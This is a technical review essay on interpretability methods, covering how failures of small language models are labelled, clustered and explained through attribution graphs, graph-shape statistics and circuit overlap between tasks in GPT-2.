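The labels depend on a judgment of how much weight a word deserved. Before discussing the definitions, two annotators working independently chose the same pattern for 38.9% of 18 IFEval failures, 40.0% of 5 MATH failures and 58.3% of 12 EvalPlus failures. After the discussion, they agreed on 83.3% of 24 EvalPlus failures (95% confidence interval 64% to 93%). The main results use the labels from after the discussion, but Tan and colleagues don't report how often the annotators then agreed on IFEval or MATH.

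These are raw percentages, and two people will sometimes agree by luck. If both had assigned the IFEval labels at random in the proportions 70%, 5% and 25%, they would have agreed with probability

0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25² ≈ 0.56.

The first-round agreement on IFEval was lower than this. The comparison is rough because the annotators may have used the labels in different proportions at that stage, but it suggests that the patterns were not obvious from the heat maps. The discussion clearly helped on EvalPlus by giving the annotators a common definition. However, they could agree on which failures fit that definition even if those failures had different mechanisms.

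The annotators also judged whether an attribution explained a failure at all. They agreed in 71.4% of cases on IFEval, 50.0% on MATH and 47.4% on EvalPlus before the discussion, and in 88.2% on EvalPlus after it. These judgments also affected the clustering, because the researchers clustered only the graphs of failures that the heat maps had not explained.

### Two groupings of the same 23 graphs

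An algorithm at least applies the same rule to every graph. Tan and colleagues started with 57 failures of Qwen3-0.6B from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, and set aside 34 that the heat maps had explained. For each of the remaining 23, they recorded the relevance R at the final token position from the embedding, which is the vector before the first layer, up to the last layer. They then rescaled these values to make the failures comparable:

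profile(layer) = (R(layer) − R(embedding)) / |R(last layer)|.

The result for each failure is a list of 29 numbers that describes how the preference for the wrong token builds up. The lists were grouped by k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. In the largest group, of 13 failures, relevance grew at a nearly steady rate. In a group of 7 it rose quickly at first and slowly later, and in a group of 3 it levelled off early and surged near the end.

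The second grouping divided relevance by its origin instead of its timing. Relevance can come from the marker at the start of the text or from the other tokens, and Tan and colleagues call the remainder, which the incoming edges do not account for, "self bias". Attention heads often direct much of their attention to the start marker whatever the text is about, a pattern called an attention sink. The self bias can also include propagation errors, because the propagation does not conserve relevance exactly.

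To compare the two groupings, they used the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index considers every pair of items and counts the pairs on which two groupings agree, either because both put the two items together or because both keep them apart:

RI = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs.

With 23 failures there are 253 pairs. Unrelated groupings will agree on many of them by chance. If both had groups of 13, 3 and 7, for instance, they would agree on about 52% of pairs on average. The adjusted index corrects for this:

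ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E),

where E is the average Rand index of random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and groupings that agree no more than chance have an ARI of about 0. For the groupings by timing and by origin, it was −0.004.

Grouping the failures by timing alone gives three types, and grouping them by origin alone gives different ones. If each type corresponded to one underlying fault, and that fault shaped both properties, the groupings should have matched. Tan and colleagues similarly write that no single clustering scheme captures the diversity of the failures. They treat the groups as descriptive and warn against relying on the group of three.

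The simulations in *Statistical power for cluster analysis* suggest that the distance between groups matters much more than the number of items, and that 23 graphs would often be enough to reveal sharply distinct groups. With 20 items in three equal groups whose centres were far apart, k-means detected the grouping 69% of the time. However, the simulated data had only two measurements per item, compared with 29 here. K-means also divides items into three groups whenever it is set to find three, even if the items vary continuously. An ARI near zero may therefore mean that timing and origin are unrelated, or that one of them has no real groups.

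Failures that differ in these two properties could still share a mechanism. Both properties are totals for entire vectors, and the same faulty head could produce different totals in a 50-token prompt and a 200-token prompt.

### Patterns found in all 23 graphs

The averages across graphs were more regular than the clusters. Self bias made up about 73% of the relevance that did not come from the start marker in the early layers, and about half in the middle and late layers. The share from other tokens was highest in the middle layers, and the start marker's influence grew towards the end. Tan and colleagues interpret this as three phases, in which the model establishes a bias, integrates the context and then amplifies the bias. The largest change in each source between neighbouring layers was mostly between layers 20 and 26, with the model's 28 layers numbered from 0. They call this the model's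 "decision moment" and suggest directing repairs at the last six to eight layers.

The phases appear in every failure, but the analysis has no graphs of matched successes for comparison. The phases could therefore be a feature of everything Qwen3-0.6B writes rather than a common cause of its failures.

There is good reason to expect this. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that transformer language models in general process text in four overlapping stages, and finds that attention in the early layers stays closer to neighbouring tokens. Self bias should also dominate early for any output, because little information from other positions has reached the vector at the final position by then. At the end of the network, all the relevance is at the final position, because the model computes the next token's logits only from the vector there. Attention spreads this relevance over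 the other positions as it is traced back through the layers, so the profiles rise whatever the failure.

The late transitions may be partly an effect of the same rise. Relevance at the final position averaged 0.66 at the embedding and 18.85 at the last layer. If it grew by the same percentage at every layer, about 13%, it would increase by less than 0.1 at the first layer and by about 2.1 at the last. The largest change would then always come at the end, even without a moment of decision. Constant percentage growth can't be the whole explanation, because in the largest group the total grew almost linearly.

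Rana's study of banned words shows how much comparing failures with successes can change the interpretation. Rana tested one plausible reason for using a forbidden word, that the model pays more attention to the word than to the negation in front of it. This happened in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it cannot explain why the ban failed. By contrast, the ban raised the word's probability about twice as often in failures (27%) as in successes (13%). The first version of the paper classified failures without measuring how often the same signs occurred in successes, and Rana lists this among the errors corrected in the revised version.

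Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, also attributed both right and wrong answers. Their model, which fills in an answer over many passes, had to follow a chain of facts to one of two options. They tested the hypothesis that wrong answers draw on distracting facts. In 286 successes, the support for the right option was concentrated on the facts that lead to it. In 69 failures, the support for the wrong option was likewise concentrated on the facts that the model cited. Where the cited chain differed from the correct one, the attribution did not favour either. The wrong answers thus had much the same orderly pattern as the right ones, not the visible difference expected under the hypothesis. The result may not carry over to Qwen3, which writes its answers from left to right, and the analysis left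 out 145 answers that counted neither as successes nor as this type of failure.

Tan and colleagues also use the phases to explain their earlier results. They propose that the failures a heat map explains come from faulty context integration in the middle layers, and that in the failures that need a graph, late bias overrides the context. But the statistics cover only failures that the heat maps did not explain, so the proposal about the middle layers concerns failures outside the sample.

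### The same prompts in larger models

Tan and colleagues ran the same prompts through larger Qwen3 models, which is the closest they come to a comparison with correct answers. The 1.7B and 4B models corrected most of the 0.6B model's IFEval failures. As model size increased, the relevance of the instruction went from roughly neutral to clearly negative, meaning the instruction came to count against the wrong token. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. They report a similar trend over the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest changes early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers.

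Some of this trend is unavoidable. The relevance scores add up approximately to the difference between the two logits, so the total has to become negative when a model switches to the right token. Only the distribution of the change is informative. In the corrected cases, the scores for the instruction, the rest of the prompt and the answer so far all became negative, so this doesn't show that the instruction in particular caused the improvement. The researchers also chose the cases because the smallest model, or an early stage of training, had failed on them, so almost any other model would do better on them.

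They also suggest that larger models rely less on the start marker. In one MATH failure, the marker's average contribution fell from 0.145 in the 0.6B model to 0.041 in the 8B model, but the contributions from the other tokens and from self bias fell too. The marker's share of the three combined was 28% in the smaller model and 31% in the larger one. All these figures ignore the sign of the contributions.

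A larger model has different weights throughout, so its success on two prompts that the smaller model fails cannot show which part of the smaller model caused either failure, or that the same part caused both.

### Masking words in the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested their attributions by masking input tokens. In each of 60 random failures from all four benchmarks, they masked tokens in order from the highest score down until the wrong token was no longer the most likely output. This worked in all 60 cases and took an average of 1.7 tokens. It took 2.0 tokens with scores from an older variant of relevance propagation and 3.7 with plain gradients, which left two of the failures unchanged.

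For each failure, the test shows that the model's error depended on a few words near the top of the ranking. This is useful for debugging prompts, one of the applications the researchers propose. It does not show that the model gave the right answer once those words were masked, because any change in the top token counts as a success. The comparison also lacks a baseline that masks random words. Since even the gradient scores worked in 58 of the 60 cases, many of these errors may be easy to change.

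The test leaves open whether the failures share an internal cause. The researchers masked different words in each prompt and changed nothing inside the model, so sixty unrelated faults could have produced the same result as a single shared one. Masking also doesn't test the most common label, "underweight relevant tokens", because it removes words that had a strong influence, while the label describes words that had too little. Suppose that masking "halls", the last word before the comma, stopped Qwen3-0.6B from writing the comma. This would show that "halls" had made the comma more likely, but not why the ban on commas had failed to prevent it. To find that out, the researchers would have to strengthen the influence of the word "commas" at a particular place inside the model, then check whether the comma disappeared and whether the same change corrected other failures with this label.

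## Graph shape as a sign of error in reasoning and retrieval

Tan and colleagues clustered only 23 failures, with no graphs of correct answers for comparison. Two other studies used much larger samples of both right and wrong answers and reduced each graph to statistics that describe its shape, such as the number of nodes and how densely they connect. Both found that the graphs of wrong answers tend to differ in shape from those of right answers. In mathematical and logical reasoning, a classifier trained to recognise the difference on one task mostly failed on the others. In questions answered from retrieved documents, the difference looked the same on three datasets.

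### From a reasoning step to a list of numbers

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied step-by-step solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The problems were Boolean expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers; and word problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

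A larger language model labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two checks agreed. They discarded all steps after the first wrong one in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

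Their method has five stages:

1. Replace each MLP block with a transcoder that reads and writes at that layer only.
2. Run the model on the text up to the last token of a step, and trace its most likely next tokens back to the input.
3. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence.
4. Compute a fixed list of statistics from the graph.
5. Feed the list to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which scores how likely the step is to be wrong.

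The statistics fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty. Node statistics describe how strongly the features are active, how much influence the nodes have and how many features are active at each layer. Topological statistics describe how the nodes are connected, including the density of edges, the number of disconnected pieces and the shortest path from input to output.

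None of these numbers identifies a feature, so a feature for multiplication and a feature for capital cities count equally if they have the same activation and the same place in the graph. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their classifier.

### How well the statistics detected errors

The main measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

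| Task | Steps | Share wrong | AUROC from graph statistics | AUROC of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

On every task, the graph statistics beat all the alternatives, which used the model's output probabilities or internal activations without building a graph. But the result is less useful for catching errors than one might expect from the 92.5%. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag 114 of the 120 wrong ones along with about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of its warnings would be right.

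The topological statistics, which measure how the nodes connect, contributed the least. Removing them lowered the AUROC for arithmetic from 92.5% to 90.9%, compared with 89.6% without the global statistics and 88.3% without the node statistics. These families of statistics overlap, so each can partly make up for the loss of another, but most of the signal was available without the topological ones.

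The graphs of wrong steps also had no distinctive shape. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the range of the correct ones. Some correct steps lay in a region without errors, but many others looked just like wrong steps.

A graph taken at the end of a step comes after the model has written any mistake in that step, so its shape may reflect a consequence of the mistake, such as greater uncertainty about how to continue. Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs taken at the end of the previous step. The AUROC fell to 68.7% on Boolean problems and 86.0% on arithmetic, and stayed about the same on word problems, so consequences of the mistake can't account for the whole signal. But the earlier graphs might predict errors without explaining them, because their shape could reflect the difficulty of the next step rather than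 the fault that causes the error.

### Training on one task and testing on another

If errors had a common shape, a classifier trained on one task should recognise them on another. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination:

| Training task | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
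| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

The paper concludes that the signatures of error are highly specific to each domain, although the classifier partly transferred between Boolean and arithmetic problems. These two tasks have almost the same prompt and both involve simplifying expressions in brackets, so the classifier may have picked up a common fault or only a common format. Scores below 50% would mean that a sign of error on one task is a sign of correctness on another, but the Boolean test set contains only about 50 wrong steps, so its score of 45.8% could easily be chance.

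Training on all three tasks nearly restored the results for arithmetic and word problems. But a set of decision trees can learn a separate rule for each task, so this result is not evidence of a common signature.

### Two repairs that changed one feature each

Zhao and colleagues report two cases in which they corrected an error by changing a single feature. In the first, the model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the remaining 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the statistics that mattered most pointed to an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

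The second expression was (−(5 + (4 × 9))). The model reached 41 inside the brackets and then computed −1 − 41 = −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a feature for multiplication, and the model answered −41.

Each intervention shows that a feature could change the outcome, which the classifier's score can't show. But the original fault may have been elsewhere. In the first case, the model might have lost track of the outer brackets, so that both operations were still possible, and suppressing multiplication would then have made addition more likely. The paper doesn't report how many other errors the researchers tried to correct, or what happened when they changed unrelated features.

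The two errors also show that failures with a common signature can need opposite repairs. The same classifier flagged both, but one repair required less multiplication and the other required more. Applying the first repair to the second error would probably not have helped.

### The shape of wrong answers from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The model sometimes gets the answer wrong even when the passages contain it. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in attribution graphs of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. From each set they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language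 model.

They began with transcoder features, as Zhao and colleagues did, but then merged the features at each token position, so the nodes of their graphs stand for tokens. They compared the graphs on six statistics:

| Statistic | What it measures | Wrong answers compared with correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Edges in the longest directed chain | Lower |
| Average degree | Edges into and out of a typical node | Lower |
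| Density | Edges as a share of all possible directed edges | Lower |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no edges | Higher |
| Branching triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | Lower |
| Maximum PageRank | Importance of the most central node, where links from important nodes count for more | Higher |

The graphs of wrong answers were shallower, sparser and more centralised than those of correct answers. The pattern held on all three datasets, and Guo and colleagues report similar results for another model, Qwen3 8B. Correct answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 18. They interpret these differences as signs that the model failed to integrate the evidence when it answered wrongly.

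The six results are not six independent pieces of evidence. With N nodes and E edges,

average degree = 2E / N and density = E / (N(N − 1)).

For graphs of the same size, both depend only on the number of edges. The share of disconnected triads also depends closely on the number of edges. In a random graph with at most one edge between any two nodes, this share is about (1 − 2 × density)³, so halving the density from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it from 51% to 73%. Removing edges also tends to shorten the longest path and break up branching triads. Five of the six differences could thus all result from fewer edges remaining in the graphs of wrong answers.

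The meaning of the branching triads is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues define them as two nodes feeding a third, which would bring information together, but explain the result as if one node were feeding several, which would spread it out.

They also trained a neural network to tell correct from incorrect answers by their graphs, using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. On average, it was 11.5% more accurate than asking Llama whether its own answer was right. They did not report training it on one dataset and testing it on another, so it is unknown whether it would work on a dataset it wasn't trained on, which Zhao and colleagues' classifier mostly failed to do.

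### Strengthening the question

To investigate the cause, Guo and colleagues gave the model 667 MuSiQue questions with a mixture of supporting and distracting passages. In correct answers, more influence flowed among the words of the question, especially in the first eight layers. In wrong answers, more flowed from the question to parts of the answer that came from the passages. They suggest that the model had matched the passages to the question superficially, before it had properly processed the question.

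To counteract this, they rescaled the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they multiplied the question's influence on the words being generated by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. That gain could come from 34 corrected answers and no new errors, or from 134 corrected answers and 100 new errors.

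The gain is evidence that the balance between question and passages matters for some errors. In one example, the model was asked which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. It gave the singer's name before the adjustment and the character's name after it. In another, the model missed the date of the Allied landings because it failed to connect the Sahel with North Africa. The same adjustment corrected both errors, but strengthening the question's influence could help with many different faults.

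Guo and colleagues do not report whether the graphs became deeper or denser after the change. They also applied all three adjustments together and did not compare them with similar changes at other layers. The experiment therefore supports their account of attention better than it supports the idea that shallow graphs cause errors.

### How both findings can be right

Guo and colleagues tested whether each statistic differs in the same direction on three fairly similar datasets, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested whether a whole classifier, with its thresholds and combinations of statistics, works on a different kind of task.

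A statistic can pass the first test while the classifier fails the second. Suppose the longest path is always two edges shorter in wrong steps than in correct ones, at 8 instead of 10 on Boolean problems and 4 instead of 6 on word problems. A decision tree trained on Boolean problems might learn to flag any path shorter than 9. On word problems it would flag every step, right or wrong, and its AUROC would be 50%. A change in the usual size of the graphs could therefore explain the poor transfer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. That result is compatible with some general sign of error and is only weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

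A general sign of error, for its part, need not come from the same parts of the model. The following two graphs are invented, but they use the errors about multiplication and *Country Strong*:

| Node | Arithmetic error | Retrieval error |
|---|---|---|
| A | The multiplication sign in the prompt | The singer's name in a passage |
| B | A feature for multiplication | A feature for country singers |
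| C | A feature for the product of 7 and 14 | A feature for answering with a person's name |
| D | The output "98" | The singer's name as output |

If both graphs have the edges A→B, B→C, C→D and A→C, the longest path in each has three edges and the density of each is 4 / (4 × 3) = 0.33. All six of Guo and colleagues' statistics would be equal, as would any other that depends only on which nodes connect. Yet the graphs share no features. Setting the multiplication feature to zero might correct the first error, but the second graph does not contain that feature.

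Both errors might still produce a shallower graph than a correct answer would, because the model skipped a necessary step in each. It left out an addition in the arithmetic error and the link from actor to character in the retrieval error. A shallow graph would then be a useful warning sign, but a developer couldn't tell from the shallowness which part to repair.

### Other causes of a common shape

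Graph statistics are hard to compare even for networks unrelated to language. van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, warn that many of these statistics depend on the number of nodes and the average degree, so comparing networks that differ in either can give spurious results. Choosing a threshold that makes the networks equal in both can also distort them, by including weak connections or leaving out important ones.

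Several ordinary differences between right and wrong answers could therefore affect the shape of an attribution graph. The two studies dealt with them to different degrees:

| Possible cause | Zhao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | No control reported | Retrieved context of fixed size, but no control reported for the length of the answer |
| Number of active features or nodes | Included in the classifier, then removed with the other global statistics | No control reported |
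| Model confidence | Tested alone, and removed with the other global statistics | Self-judgment tested alone |
| Difficulty of the problem | Arithmetic tested separately at 5, 7 and 10 operators | No control reported |
| Pruning threshold | About 80% of influence, with no alternatives reported | No test reported |

Zhao and colleagues control for confidence fairly convincingly. On arithmetic, the probability of the top token gave an AUROC of only 61.9%, while the classifier still reached 89.6% without any of the global statistics, so uncertainty about the next token can't account for most of the classifier's performance. In Guo and colleagues' study, the graphs predicted errors better than the model's own judgment did, but correct and incorrect answers given with equal confidence might still have graphs of the same shape.

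Difficulty is only partly controlled for. The graph statistics kept their advantage at each number of operators, so they do not merely distinguish long expressions from short ones. But steps within an expression also differ in difficulty. Multiplying −9 by 54 is harder than adding 3 and 5, and a harder step could activate more features whether or not the model gets it right.

The most serious gap is the lack of a control for length. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders keep up to 128 features active per token at each of 32 layers, so every extra token can add up to 4,096 active features. The total number of active features was one of the statistics that best separated right from wrong steps on word problems, but it may largely measure how much text came before. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies graphs of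 the written steps rather than of the model's internals, notes that incorrect solutions are typically longer. Zhao and colleagues also cut each solution off at its first error, so a wrong step is always the last one they kept. A classifier given only the token count and the step's position would show how much of the signal these two factors explain.

In Guo and colleagues' graphs, the longest path can grow with the number of tokens, so correct answers might have deeper graphs because they spell out more steps. If the incorrect answers were longer instead, the measured difference in depth would be an underestimate. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of the same length would show whether length explains the difference.

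### Null models and patterns found in every graph

One way to allow for size and density is to compare each graph with a null model, a set of random graphs with the same basic properties. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists a tool by Michael J. Kenney that does this for attribution graphs. Kenney ran it on 99 graphs from nine task categories, including arithmetic, code and safety, and described the results in a forum post.

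The tool counts how often each of the 16 possible patterns of edges among three nodes occurs. It then produces 1,000 random versions of the graph by repeatedly swapping the ends of edges. For example, A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B, which leaves every node with the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. For each pattern i, the comparison gives a score

Zᵢ = (count in the real graph − average count in the random graphs) / standard deviation in the random graphs.

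Larger graphs tend to have more extreme scores, so Kenney divides each score by the overall size of the list:

normalised Zᵢ = Zᵢ / √(Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z₁₆²).

If only three patterns had non-zero scores, a small graph with scores of 6, −2 and −3 and a large one with scores of 60, −20 and −30 would both have the normalised profile 0.86, −0.29 and −0.43. In the 99 graphs, the rank correlation between the most prominent pattern's score and the number of edges was 0.86 before normalisation and −0.02 after.

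That pattern was the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. It was more common in each of the 99 graphs than in the graph's random versions, with an average score of 25.7. The profiles of different task categories were also very similar, and no two categories resembled each other more than randomly formed groups of graphs did.

The choice of null model may explain part of this result. Edges in an attribution graph only run forwards, so two nodes can never influence each other and three can never form a cycle. Kenney says that the random graphs obeyed the same rule, but he also reports that mutual links and cycles were much rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, which is possible only if the random graphs contained some. In that case the scores for feedforward loops are probably too high. Three nodes that all connect always form a feedforward loop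 if edges can only run forwards, but if each edge has a random direction, they do so in six of eight cases and form a cycle in the other two. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) describes more generally how a null model that ignores a network's hierarchy can produce misleading patterns.

The method of building the graph also affects the profile. Kenney traced 21 prompts with both cross-layer and single-layer transcoders. Feedforward loops were the most prominent pattern in all 21 single-layer graphs, but a simple chain was slightly more prominent in 13 of the cross-layer graphs. For one graph, he varied the pruning threshold and compared the resulting profiles on a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions. Their similarity scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, while scores between task categories ranged from 0.90 to 0.998. Changing the threshold could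 thus alter a profile at least as much as changing the task.

A pattern found in every graph is not evidence that two failures have a common cause. One of the 99 graphs was for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin", and another was for a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. Both had far more feedforward loops than their random versions. A pattern this general can still reveal something about transformers or the tracing method, and it can provide a baseline for spotting unusual graphs.

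Even within the Dallas graph, feedforward loops had different effects. In one, all three edges strengthened the answer "Austin". In another, the direct edge was negative and weakened a general tendency to name a capital. The pattern leaves out the signs of the edges, so it doesn't distinguish supporting an answer from suppressing it.

Biologists have met the same problem in networks of genes that regulate one another. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* examined nearly 17 million simulated circuits of three genes. Each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, and nearly 90% could perform more than 100. The paper concludes that function can't be inferred from wiring without knowing how each gene combines its inputs. *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* objects that this conclusion depends on what counts as a function. Wiring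 does constrain broader properties, such as how a circuit's possible states are organised, and these depend heavily on whether the circuit has feedback loops. Attribution graphs can't be sorted by that feature, because none of them contains a feedback loop.

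## Tasks whose circuits overlap

Statistics such as density or longest path ignore which parts of the model a graph contains, whereas overlap counts the heads, MLP blocks or connections that two circuits share. Researchers have mostly measured overlap between tasks rather than between single failures. They find a circuit for each task by intervening on the model over many prompts, then compare the parts in the two circuits. If the parts are nearly the same, this suggests that the model solves both tasks in the same way.

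The best early evidence for this conclusion came from GPT-2 Medium, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded to the criticism that each circuit explains only one narrow task. If a model used a different circuit for every task, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They therefore took a task with a known circuit and looked for the same circuit in another task.

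### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

The known circuit was for indirect object identification (IOI). One prompt begins with Matthew and Robert having fun at school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The right continuation is "Matthew", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 test prompts.

In the other task, Colored Objects, a prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks "What color is the pencil?" A solved example comes first to show the format. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

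Merullo and colleagues found both circuits by path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one part of the model on another. They replaced a head's output with its value on a similar prompt that has a different answer, let the change reach only the logits, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the heads with the largest effects, and repeated this search back through the model.

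| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "Robert" | Largely the same heads detect the second "pencil" |
| Pass on the result | Inhibition heads write a signal that steers attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads bring information about the pencil to the final position |
| Copy an answer | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and raise its logit | Largely the same mover heads attend to the colours and raise the logit of the one they attend to most |
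| Suppress a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the logit of "Robert" | The same head has almost no effect |

In both tasks, the model uses a repeated word to decide which of several candidates to copy. The middle step differs, since the inhibition heads in one task mark the candidate to avoid, while the content gatherers in the other mark the one to choose. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, about the level of guessing, whereas blocking random heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%.

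To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each step. The circuits shared 25 heads. The IOI circuit had four others, three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the Colored Objects circuit had three content gatherers. This gives

overlap = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 25 / 32 = 78%.

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share only about two.

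### Making one circuit behave like the other

The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they attended to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example. Their signal was slightly harmful, since replacing it with the signal from another prompt increased the model's preference for the right answer by 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours, as they attend only to the wrong name in IOI.

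They therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours at the final position. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The result for the negative mover head is unsurprising because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are more interesting because they work mainly through the mover heads. After the change to all four heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both effects were predicted from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads does the same job in both tasks, although the measurements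 cover only prompts that the model answered correctly before the change.

The result is weaker evidence about why the model failed. The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours, so the intervention could correct errors with different causes. Merullo and colleagues found more than one cause. One mover head was overly sensitive to the word "brown", which accounted for many of the errors, and the model also favoured some positions in the list over others. Suppressing the wrong colours should reduce errors from both causes without removing either.

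The four heads they changed were the ones missing from the Colored Objects circuit. The overlap suggested that the two tasks were comparable, but the difference between the circuits showed where to intervene.

### Less similar tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, so the 78% overlap is not typical of two tasks. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible later year. Only 3 of the 18 parts in its circuit were also in the IOI circuit, and 4 were in the Colored Objects circuit. In a task about capital cities, 4 of the 16 parts were in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

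These counts are 17% to 25% of the new circuit, but the 78% is a share of all the parts in either circuit. Measured the same way as the 78%, the overlap between Greater-Than and IOI is 3 / (18 + 29 − 3), or 7%. The new circuits include MLP blocks, but the researchers counted only heads for IOI and Colored Objects, so the overlap would leave out any MLP block that all the tasks rely on.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that in five newer models, circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. They also found that ablating another task's circuit often hurts performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. These results cast doubt on what the contrast between 78% and 7% seemed to show in 2023, that circuits overlap more when models solve the tasks by similar methods.

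Even for the original pair of tasks, the overlap became smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task:

| Model | Heads shared among the top ten | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 5 / 15 = 0.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 / 20 = 0 |

This preliminary analysis covered only the last step of each circuit, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL solves the tasks in different ways. Of the model's top ten heads for IOI, four acted as mover heads on both tasks and one as a negative mover head on both, even though none was among the top ten for Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths for doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) have since found circuits that have different edges but still work on one another's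 inputs. They point out that the 78% rests on a single extraction of each circuit, without statistical controls.

### Counting nodes and counting edges

Two circuits can have the same heads but connect them differently, so their overlap also depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. For example, we can simplify the two GPT-2 Medium circuits to one head per step. The IOI circuit then has the edges input → duplicate-token head → inhibition head → mover head → output, and a direct edge from the input to the mover head, through which the mover head reads the candidate names. The Colored Objects circuit is the same except that a content gatherer replaces the inhibition head.

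| | IOI only | Both | Colored Objects only | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Inhibition head | Input, duplicate-token head, mover head, output | Content gatherer | 4 / 6 = 0.67 |
| Edges | Duplicate-token → inhibition; inhibition → mover | Input → duplicate-token; input → mover; mover → output | Duplicate-token → gatherer; gatherer → mover | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |

Edge overlap is a stricter measure than node overlap and is usually lower, because two circuits share an edge only if both of its ends are the same. Replacing one head therefore changes every edge that touches it. Neither measure shows which variable the shared parts carry.

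### Running one task's circuit on another

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tests more directly whether two tasks use the same mechanism. If they do, the circuit for one task should also be able to perform the other. The paper tests this on nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, whose heads and MLP blocks have 32,491 possible connections.

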